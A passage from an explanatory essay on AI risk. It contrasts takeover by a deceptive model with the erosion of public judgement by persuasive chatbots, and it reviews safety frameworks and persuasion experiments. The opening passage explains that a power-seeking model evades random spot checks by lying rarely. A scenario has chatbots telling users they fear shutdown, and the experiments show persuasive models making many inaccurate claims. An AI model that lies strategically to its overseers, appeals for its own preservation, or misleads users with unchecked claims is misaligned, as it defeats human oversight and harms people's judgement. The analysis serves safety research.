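The two kinds of deception also require different methods of detection. Suppose the engineer secretly repeats one test in five, picking at random, and always catches a false report when she does. A model that falsifies ten reports has only about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping detection. A model that reports honestly until it lies about the one test that matters has an 80% chance. A power-seeking model therefore does best to lie rarely, so years of accurate reports are weaker evidence of honesty than they seem.

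Slanted answers are frequent, so an outside auditor can collect as many as she likes. Suppose she asks 1,000 questions about contested laws and finds that 600 of the answers favour AI companies. If fair answers would favour them half the time, chance would produce a result that lopsided less than once in a billion audits. But she would have difficulty justifying the assumption that fair answers would split evenly, since the evidence on some of these laws may really favour the companies. She would also have to test the chatbot's users to learn whether their judgement had suffered.

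If the engineer discovers the false report soon enough, she can withdraw the next model, but she can't do so after a takeover. Epistemic corruption is lasting but need not be permanent. Voters can hold another referendum, and people who have lost the habit of comparing sources can learn it again. Recovery will be slow if newspapers have closed, or if people's judgement has become so poor that they see nothing to fix.

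To carry out a takeover, a model would have to understand how its developers supervise it, follow a plan for months and eventually overcome people with their own AI tools. But chatbots can already write slanted answers for large audiences.

The most important difference in practice is probably that the two kinds of deception need different defences. The company can guard against false reports by having a different model repeat the tests, keeping logs that the tester cannot edit and limiting what the tester can do. None of this helps with the slanted answer if the company's managers asked for it. Protection then has to come from outside the company, such as from journalists, auditors, rival chatbots or a law that makes companies publish their chatbots' instructions. Training that made the model perfectly obedient would prevent the false report but make it easier for managers to get slanted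 answers. Training that made it honest would help with both, as long as honesty included not misleading people by omission.

### The case for treating persuasion as a separate risk

The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes argued in 2021 that persuasive AI poses risks somewhat distinct from those of power-seeking AI. This was partly because Barnes thought persuasion would be easier to learn, making it plausible that AI would become a major influence on opinion several years before it could make long-term plans across many areas of life. A persuasive conversation lasts minutes or hours, developers can ask listeners straight afterwards whether they have changed their minds, and skilled human persuaders provide plenty of examples to imitate. Seizing power takes much longer and gives a system far less feedback to learn from.

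Like Mercier, Barnes did not expect a short conversation with an untrusted stranger to change people's behaviour much. Friends and partners probably have much more influence, but a human persuader has limited time for each person. An AI companion could spend months with millions of people. Barnes imagined an assistant that is hard to replace, wins its user's trust by being right about everyday matters, and then summarises the news for that user. In Barnes's pessimistic scenario, companies threatened with regulation have their companion chatbots win sympathy by telling users they are afraid of being modified or shut down.

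The long-term danger Barnes described concerns how ideologies spread. Many religions and political movements want to convert outsiders and keep their members' children. They succeed only partly, because ideas change as people pass them on and children pick up other views. Persuasive AI could remove these obstacles, which would favour whichever ideologies spread most aggressively. People might then let their families hear only from AI systems that shared their beliefs, for fear that other systems would manipulate them. Societies could split into groups that cannot cooperate, or settle into stable authoritarian rule. They would also be worse at handling dangerous technologies.

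Barnes's argument for a separate category rests on more than timing. Even if developers solved alignment in the narrow sense that AI systems do what their operators ask, operators could still ask for propaganda. Well-meaning operators might also train a system to persuade when they wanted it to explain, because raters can easily mistake a convincing answer for a correct one. One reply to Barnes pointed out that this problem is worst in philosophy, where there is no agreed way to check an answer. So even with obedient AI systems, people might reason badly, with the AI's help, about what they should value.

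Barnes had doubts about the distinction and was unsure whether to treat persuasion as a separate threat, an example of the difficulty of alignment, or a background change in the world. Barnes guessed that persuasion, apart from alignment, was perhaps a tenth as large a threat as the standard alignment failures. But the categories overlap, and Barnes thought that a quarter of the scenarios resembling alignment failure might involve society-wide persuasion and almost all would involve some deception.

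The threat may also be smaller than it looked. Barnes had the impression that most earlier alarms about declining public reasoning, including those about social media, had been wrong or exaggerated. Some people who profess absurd beliefs may be showing loyalty to a group rather than stating something they would act on. AI might change such beliefs easily but with little effect on what people do.

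The timing argument looks weaker now than it did in 2021. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) still ranks persuasion among the most important AI capabilities to worry about. But a note added to the essay says that better-than-human persuasion now seems somewhat less likely to arrive before AI can fully automate AI research. AI that can do that can probably also make the long-term plans that Barnes expected to come later. Barnes's point about narrow alignment is unaffected, because it depends on what operators want and what raters can check, not on which capability comes first.

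### Losing control to persuasion tools

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, asked in 2020 whether AI could cause humans to lose control of their future even if no AI system had goals. He considered several kinds of persuasion tool, including software that analyses which messages work on which people, feeds that choose what people read, chatbots, and "coaches" that advise a human persuader. Governments, companies and movements would use these tools for their own purposes.

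Small improvements could matter because they compound. If a message spreads 10% better at each round of sharing, after ten rounds it will have about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) the reach of an otherwise identical message. Larger movements would also have more money and data to improve their tools, and the tools would get better with use. Kokotajlo thought the likely result was fewer, more powerful ideologies whose followers would be harder to reach with contrary evidence.

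For Kokotajlo, the date that matters in an AI takeover is the last one on which people could still have reduced the risk, which may come long before any AI takes power. If public debate deteriorated so badly that governments could no longer recognise or respond to dangerous AI, that date might pass while every AI system was still obedient.

Kokotajlo expected a gradual and fairly modest decline, because defences would improve too, and gave only a 5% chance that persuasion tools were a more important problem than alignment. The historical comparisons are inconclusive. People have blamed the printing press for religious wars and radio for the rise of totalitarian movements. One commenter suggested that a new medium becomes more truthful once more people can publish in it, but Kokotajlo doubted that this applied to religion and politics.

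A reply to Barnes described a less exotic scenario in which AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and doubles the effect of propaganda, without charismatic chatbots and with little technology beyond what existed in 2021. Humans still give the orders in both this scenario and Kokotajlo's, so neither is a takeover in which AI systems gain power. Both are better described as epistemic corruption severe enough to leave people unable to prevent such a takeover.

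### One capability that serves both

Linch holds that AI persuasion could lead to takeover and could also be catastrophic without one. Better-than-human persuasion would be a key capability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to takeover. Even without a takeover, it could give people false beliefs just when they need to manage the arrival of superhuman AI. It could also lock in preferences that people would have abandoned after better reflection, which could make the long-term future worse.

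Linch uses "superhuman" persuasion to mean that an AI is substantially better at politics than Bill Clinton and at diplomacy than Zhou Enlai, which doesn't require arguments that work like hypnosis. Linch puts AI systems of mid-2026 somewhere between professional persuaders and the best humans in laboratory conversations, but only between average people and professionals in the real world. One reason for the lower real-world estimate is that industries that depend on persuasion have adopted language models at about the normal rate for office work. If the models were as persuasive in practice as in the laboratory, Linch would expect adoption to look more like that among software engineers.

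Linch's definition of persuasion includes changing what people expect others to do. Suppose an army has ten generals, and each will join a coup only if she thinks the other nine already have. An AI could tell each general that the others have joined. The message is false at first because none of them has, but it becomes true once they all believe it and join. The generals end up with accurate beliefs about one another and reason as well as they did before, yet the government falls. As with the deals that Binder described, the AI gains power without causing epistemic corruption.

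The harms can also reinforce each other. In the example of the AI company, the slanted answer defeated the inspection law, so nobody outside the company will repeat the tester's work. Suppose the engineer alone would catch 60 of every 100 dangerous models before release, and she and outside inspectors together would catch 90. Without the law, 40 would be released instead of 10. The slant was part of the takeover attempt if the tester's hidden goal also shaped the chatbot's answer, or ordinary corporate lobbying if managers ordered it to save money. It helped the misaligned model just as much in either case.

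### Losing control with nobody taking it

Humans could also lose their influence without a seizure of power or a campaign of persuasion. Bales calls this "systemic control loss". As AI systems become better, faster or cheaper than people at more tasks, companies and governments hand those tasks over to them. Any that refuse will lose out to competitors that delegate. Eventually the most powerful groups may have delegated most of their important decisions to AI.

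Bales gives two reasons to think this could turn out badly even if every system performs well. Many of the systems would serve the narrow interests of one company or country, and competition between them could enrich a few people at everyone else's expense, or waste resources on conflicts such as wars. Systems might also perform best when they pursue something easy to measure. An AI that maximised a country's economic output might choose a highly polluting industrial policy that left people no better off.

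Markets and governments already have both faults, but Bales argues that AI could make them worse. Citing Kulveit and colleagues (2025), Bales suggests that a society run by AI would respond less to human preferences than one run by people. AI systems could also do more damage because they would be more capable. People might then struggle to regain control because those in power might benefit from the arrangement, any group that stopped using AI would fall behind, and people who had lost their skills might not be able to work out what was going wrong.

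This scenario requires no deception. Like epistemic corruption, it has no hidden goal and no decisive moment, but it could be as hard to reverse as a takeover. Judged by its outcome, it is one, since AI systems end up with power that humans cannot take back. The distinction between the two risks therefore helps in describing causes and choosing defences, but it doesn't separate a catastrophe from a lesser harm, because a slow process that nobody intended could end as badly as a successful plot.

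Damaged judgement is one part of Bales's larger scenario, a "polycrisis" in which several harms from AI each make society worse at dealing with the others. Disinformation and rapid change could leave people ignorant and unable to agree on what is happening. Inequality could cause unrest, repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, and wealth could shield the people with the most power to act. These harms would also make a deliberate takeover easier, because AI systems that already held much of the power would need less skill to seize the rest, and a divided society would be slower to resist.

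Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate. The paper sets aside ways in which AI might strengthen society's defences, so it doesn't estimate how likely the bad outcome is. It also assumes a world where many humans and institutions still share power and change is slow enough for people to follow. Much faster AI progress may leave little time for a slow loss of control before the more familiar takeover risk arises.

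### How developers classify manipulation

The largest AI companies publish rules for testing whether their models could cause severe harm. Google and OpenAI both treat manipulation of the public and models escaping human control as separate problems.

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 and kept it in version 3.1, dated April 17, 2026, the newest version on Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* page. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind (2026) runs experiments with human participants to see how close its models are to the threshold.

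Google calls the threshold exploratory and places it under misuse, beside weapons and cyberattacks. It advises against very costly security to prevent theft of such a model, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. A separate part of the framework covers misalignment. It addresses models that understand their situation and can get around basic oversight, so that Google could not rule out their significantly undermining human control. Google may address misuse by verifying users' identities and policing their accounts, while for misalignment it may limit what a model can do and monitor the model's written reasoning, including during risky work inside the company.

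The false test report would clearly fall under misalignment, but the slanted answer is harder to classify. Google defines misuse as harm by "threat actors", so the manipulation threshold covers an outsider who uses a model to spread propaganda. It doesn't obviously cover a company that slants its own chatbot, or a chatbot that has picked up a slant from training on users' approval. Google also considers misuse by insiders and judges that controls such as background checks are enough, but those controls would not stop a slant that senior managers had approved.

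OpenAI's position has changed more. It originally tracked persuasion as one of four categories of severe risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Persuasion is also absent from its separate list of capabilities that need more research. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

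To qualify for tracking under the 2025 rules, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A gradual decline in people's judgement fits these criteria poorly, however much harm it does, because it is slow, hard to measure and hard to trace to a particular model. OpenAI did, however, put deception of overseers on the research list, under headings for models that undermine their safeguards and models that deliberately perform differently in safety tests.

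A critical commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects to the removal of persuasion and to the general approach of defending only against threats that a company can describe in detail. The second objection is especially strong for epistemic corruption, since even people who worry about it disagree on how it would unfold. But thresholds exist to set a clear point at which to delay a release, and a company that tracked every vaguely described danger would have no such point.

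Manipulation reappeared in May 2026 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It describes three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks. In the top tier for loss of control, for example, monitoring a model and its written reasoning cannot reliably reveal whether it is evading human control. Manipulation has no tiers because OpenAI considers its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

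The new document did not replace the older rules, which OpenAI (2026) said were still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise them too. It cited a security incident and a forthcoming model's hacking ability, and did not mention persuasion.

Monitoring a chatbot after release is a sensible way to catch outsiders who use it for propaganda, because their accounts and requests leave evidence. It is less suited to finding a slant that comes from the company's own training, since the conversations would look like ordinary use. To find that slant, someone would have to compare the chatbot's answers with a fair standard, as the auditor of the inspection law tried to do.

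## Experiments that measure how far AI can change opinions in one conversation

Slanting public debate and winning over a suspicious official both depend partly on how well an AI system can change people's minds. Early experiments suggested that language models were about as persuasive as people. More recent experiments, which used newer models and longer conversations, have found language models more persuasive than champion debaters.

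### The earlier picture

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared language models with human persuaders. The average difference in persuasiveness was 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Results varied between studies more than chance would explain, but seven studies were too few to show how much the model, topic and format each mattered.

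This average relies heavily on older models and single messages. Three of the seven studies used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and four had the model write one message instead of holding a conversation. The researchers stopped searching for studies in May 2025.

It was also unclear whether conversation made AI more persuasive. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, messages that drew people into an exchange were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. But in much larger experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was substantially more persuasive than a static message. A 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 shifted opinions by 6.9 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation with the same model shifted them 3.6 points more.

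### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant talked to one of 19 language models, which was instructed to persuade them of one of 707 positions on subjects such as housing, immigration and national security. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid. The average effect on participants' opinions was 9.4 points.

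The researchers varied the models' size, post-training and instructions, and what the models knew about each participant.

| What the researchers changed | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| Using a second model to pick the most persuasive reply (freely downloadable models only) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
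| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size made no reliable difference. For example, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months apart, were probably the same size, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. The researchers estimated that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points. The experiments cannot show what OpenAI changed between the two versions, or whether it meant to make the model more persuasive.

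The researchers also tried post-training models to persuade. Training them to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no detectable difference. A second method worked better. The researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Cheng and You had shown that rewarding persuasion works when the listeners are language models, and this result extends the finding to people.

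Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Hackenburg and colleagues used the reply-picking method to raise the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Anyone can download a model of that size and run it on a laptop, so a campaigner doesn't need a large company's permission to use a persuasive chatbot. The same method added only 0.6 points to the effect of the companies' own models, perhaps because those models' drafts were too similar for the choice between them to matter much.

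Instructions also affected how persuasive the models were. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 points, while those told to focus on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Storytelling and other techniques from research on human persuasion helped less. Models told to use moral reframing (recasting an argument in terms of the listener's values) or deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's experiences) were less persuasive than those told only to be persuasive.

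Personalisation had the smallest effect. Many people have feared that AI would tailor propaganda to each individual since the 2016 US election and Brexit referendum, when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica became notorious for its claims about targeting voters. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant advantage for messages that GPT-4 had tailored to their readers. The 2025 experiments were large enough to detect a small advantage, but it never exceeded one point. However, the models had little information about each participant: their initial opinion, their reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. An AI companion of the kind Barnes imagined would have far more information about its user after a year.

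### More claims, and more false ones

To find out why some chatbots persuaded better than others, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. When they told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. On average, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and for 75% among the companies' own models.

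This is strong evidence that the number of claims matters, but not proof that it causes the whole effect. The researchers varied the models and instructions, not the number of claims directly, and those changes could also have affected the tone, structure or quality of the arguments.

The team then used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate too. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. Overall, it was about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version.

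The researchers estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training, instructions and personalisation. Opinions would shift by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. The chatbot would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average condition. A listener would therefore hear about 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, instead of about 5 accurate claims and 1 inaccurate one.

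Models may make false claims because they try to say so much. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model may run out of reliable facts and fall back on weaker material. Consistent with this, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Telling a large Llama model to make things up did not make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

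### Voters in three countries

Opinions about a policy may be easier to change than opinions about a famous politician. In a companion study in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* reports that these experiments had more than 5,800 participants.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the American experiment, in which more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbot was told to be respectful and stick to facts. Support for the candidate it favoured rose by around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports a rise of nearly 4 points after about six minutes of conversation. The effect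 was larger among people who had opposed the candidate, and when the chatbot discussed policies rather than personality.

Vargiu and Nai compare this with political advertising, which shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is rough because a shift on a support scale is not the same as a change in votes.

In a similar experiment with about 500 people in Massachusetts, chatbots shifted opinion on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs by more than 10 points. A likely reason for the difference is that most Americans had heard a great deal about Trump by 2024 and much less about the proposal. If so, AI will have the most influence on questions people have thought little about, including many questions about how to govern AI.

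Here too, supplying facts was among the strategies that best predicted success, but some of the claims presented as facts were inaccurate. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though both had instructions to be truthful. A company could therefore run the same chatbot for both sides and unintentionally misinform one audience more than the other.

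The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This may have made them warier than someone who asks her usual chatbot a question about an election and gets a slanted answer.

### Contests with human experts

None of these results shows how AI compares with a skilled human. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a series of contests, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. A website matched each participant with either an AI model or a human persuader, without revealing which. The two then discussed one of ten UK policies by text, typically for 14 minutes. The models included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, all given the instructions that had worked best in 2025, which were to use facts.

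The researchers recruited three groups of skilled human persuaders. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the top tenth to compete. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the ten policies and were paid to spend about eight hours researching them. They also hired canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best performer in each group won £1,000.

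| Human persuaders | Humans' effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned and spent eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see which of their own conversations had gone well and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 54% more claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could have been chance. The 4.1-point lead in the table compares the coached debaters with the AI in the same experiment. Measured the same way, the AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points, so most of the gap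 remained.

The highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, while the AI averaged 13.9 in the same experiments. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the human group.

The website did not let the human persuaders paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. Professional persuaders could do both in an ordinary text exchange, and might do even better in person. The contests also matched strangers, whereas doctors and friends can draw on trust they have already earned. The results show that AI beats experts at persuading strangers by text, which accounts for much of online campaigning but only a small part of human persuasion.

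### Why the AI won

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. To test whether this explained the AI's lead, the researchers made some of the AI models wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write replies about as long as the debaters'. The number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

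The limits changed several things at once. Participants rated the slower, briefer AI 6 to 7 points lower on a 100-point scale for how enjoyable and understanding it was, but nearly 12 points lower for how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned. The larger drop in the second set of ratings fits the idea that information made the difference. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims also predicted almost all of the variation in persuasiveness. Once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was human or AI made no significant difference.

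On this evidence, the AI did what a good debater does, but much faster, and had no special rhetorical skill. Human persuaders will not eliminate the speed advantage by gaining experience with AI, since nobody can learn to type a 294-word argument in a second. The advantage might be smaller in speech, where an AI cannot deliver its points much faster than a human.

### Persuasion without mind-reading

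A skilled human persuader might find out what a listener knows and wants, then choose arguments to suit. Psychologists call the ability to understand other people's beliefs and desires "theory of mind". *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper et al., 2026) tested whether o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, relied on this ability.

One experiment used a game in which a persuader tries to get a listener to choose a target proposal from three policy proposals. The persuader knows all the effects of each proposal, but the listener knows only some of them. The listener starts out preferring one of the other two proposals and would switch to the third if the persuader revealed everything. To win reliably, the persuader has to ask what the listener knows and values, then reveal only the facts that favour the target proposal.

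In one persuasion game, the listener was a computer program that answered questions truthfully and changed its choice only when the facts justified it. Humans won 29% of the games and o3 won 6%, which was no better than chance for the model. o3 asked fewer questions than humans and revealed about twice as many facts. It was bad at finding out the program's knowledge and preferences, but it could use that information. When the researchers displayed it on the screen, o3 won 65% of the games and humans won 22%.

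The researchers then replaced the program with people paid to choose according to assigned preferences. With those preferences hidden again, o3 won 51% of the games and human persuaders won 34%. That difference could be due to chance, since there were only 87 games. The rise in o3's win rate, from 6% against the program to 51% against people, is more informative because the same model was playing almost the same game. People may have volunteered information that the program would have withheld, or responded to confident arguments that did not fit their assigned preferences.

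This experiment and the small effect of personalisation suggest that current AI persuasion doesn't depend on a deep understanding of the listener. That may not last, because o3 persuaded very well in the game once it had the right information about its listener, and companies are building assistants that remember their users. Newer models may also be better at asking for that information.

### Signatures and donations

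Changing people's stated opinions matters less if their behaviour stays the same. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, researchers from AISI and three universities used AI models to ask people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

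In the first experiment, the share of people who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in the control group. In the second, which compared eight strategies, it was 19.7 points higher. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures, adding 16.2 points. Letting the model choose from all the strategies was the most effective, adding 23.7 points. The strategies included emotional appeals, asking for small commitments first, and helping people plan when and how to act.

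The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but it increased signatures mainly among those who already did. It therefore seems to have gained most of the extra signatures by prompting people to act on an opinion they already held. An AI system could recruit signers or demonstrators this way without giving anyone a false belief.

The two experiments found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour, but they compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and 8 in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. All eight strategies also raised signatures by similar amounts, which left little variation in behaviour for attitudes to predict.

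The last contest with human experts measured donations. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI's instructions were to explain what a donation would achieve rather than argue about the issue in general.

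These are real actions, but they involve little sacrifice. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is much easier than changing one's vote or refusing a vaccine, and nobody yet knows whether the effects would carry over to such decisions. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much participants gave.

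### Is it reasonable to change your mind?

These results at first look like good news about human reasoning. Some psychologists had argued that people reject political facts that conflict with their loyalties, but in these experiments people responded more to information than to stories or appeals to their values. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and McKenna's defence of AI persuasion relies on the same idea.

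But the participants were not very good at judging the reasons they were given. In the contests, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship to whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones and contributed as much to listeners' sense of having learned a lot.

Listeners had little chance to check what the AI told them. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. If checking a claim takes three minutes, checking all 37 of the AI's claims would take nearly two hours, and checking the slowed AI's 12 claims would take 36 minutes. People have always had to take most of what a persuader tells them on trust. The AI made three times as many claims when it was not slowed, and listeners' opinions moved further.

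Whether this was a mistake depends on why extra claims persuade people, which Hackenburg and colleagues could not determine. Each claim might add a little evidence, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a given listener. In either case, changing one's mind could be sensible if the claims were true. But listeners might also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

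Trusting a claim more when a speaker offers more arguments for it would be a reasonable rule for judging humans, who run out of things to say when they have a weak case. Suppose a listener is 50% confident that a policy is good, and human debaters can find a dozen plausible arguments for 80% of good policies but only 40% of bad ones. After hearing a dozen, she should be about 67% confident (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4)). If a chatbot can find 37 plausible arguments for any policy, good or bad, the number of arguments is not evidence either way and she should stay at 50%. If she judged the chatbot as she would a human, she would become too confident. Fluency can mislead people about AI in the same way.

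In the voter experiment, chatbots moved people towards whichever candidate the researchers had assigned. Suppose one chatbot would move a voter 3 points towards Harris and another would move her 3 points towards Trump. The opinion she would hold after seeing all the evidence and thinking it over cannot lie in both directions from where she started, so at least one chatbot would take her further from it. That chatbot would be deceptive on Tarsney's test even if everything it told her was true. Similarly, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could raise or lower belief in conspiracy theories.

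The main experiments gave each participant only one side of the argument. This makes a chatbot's effect easy to measure, but it removes the protection people normally get from hearing an opponent's reply. Talking to chatbots on both sides might leave a voter better informed, but the main experiments did not test this.

### What one conversation cannot show

The researchers paid people to take part, so the chatbots had several minutes of their full attention, which campaigners rarely get from strangers. Outside the laboratory, many people would close the window if a chatbot began to lecture them about housing policy, and the effects could be much smaller for that reason alone.

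Most of the results also come from ratings that people gave immediately after the conversation, and some people may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Follow-up surveys suggest that this doesn't explain the whole effect, though most of the effect does fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and in the voter study about a third did. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in their contests again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero.

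A shift of 1.9 points from a single conversation several months earlier is still surprising. Many people talk to chatbots every day, and the effects of repeated conversations might add up, or people might get used to the arguments and stop being persuaded by them. An experiment with one conversation cannot distinguish between these possibilities or measure the effect of trust built up over months of use.

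Finally, a changed opinion is not evidence of worse judgement. The finding closest to a measure of judgement is that listeners could not tell which persuaders were making false claims. But they could not tell with human persuaders either, and the researchers did not test the same listeners beforehand. The finding probably reflects a weakness that people already had, which AI can exploit without making it worse.

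## Experiments that compare spreading falsehoods with correcting them

In the contests with human experts, false claims persuaded listeners about as well as true ones, but those conversations were about policies, on which neither side is simply wrong. Researchers have mostly used conspiracy theories, nearly all of which are false, to test whether truth has an advantage when an AI argues. If the truth has better evidence behind it, and people can tell good evidence from bad, an AI should talk people out of a conspiracy theory more easily than into one. But an AI that is free to lie can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing.

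### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether earlier attempts to correct conspiracy beliefs had little effect because their evidence was too weak or too general. An influential view in psychology held instead that conspiracy theories meet people's psychological needs, so contrary evidence has little effect on believers. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to each person's reasons over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked to it about an unrelated topic.

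Belief in the theory fell by about 20% and was still lower two months later. It fell even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and belief in other conspiracy theories fell too. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

In 2026 the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper, warning readers of problems it was still evaluating. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data that September. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the fall in belief is still about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found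 AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan has also reproduced the result with his students in two independent experiments.

Later trials found similar results. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people and found that the effect persisted despite most of the changes. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Talking to an AI reduced their confidence in these claims more than simply being told that the claims were wrong, and the firmest believers changed most. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* found that the reduction in belief lasted.

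*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when an AI had much less published evidence to draw on. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can counter conspiracy theories while they are still emerging. Many of these trials share authors, so Nyhan's independent results are especially useful.

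### The same AI on both sides

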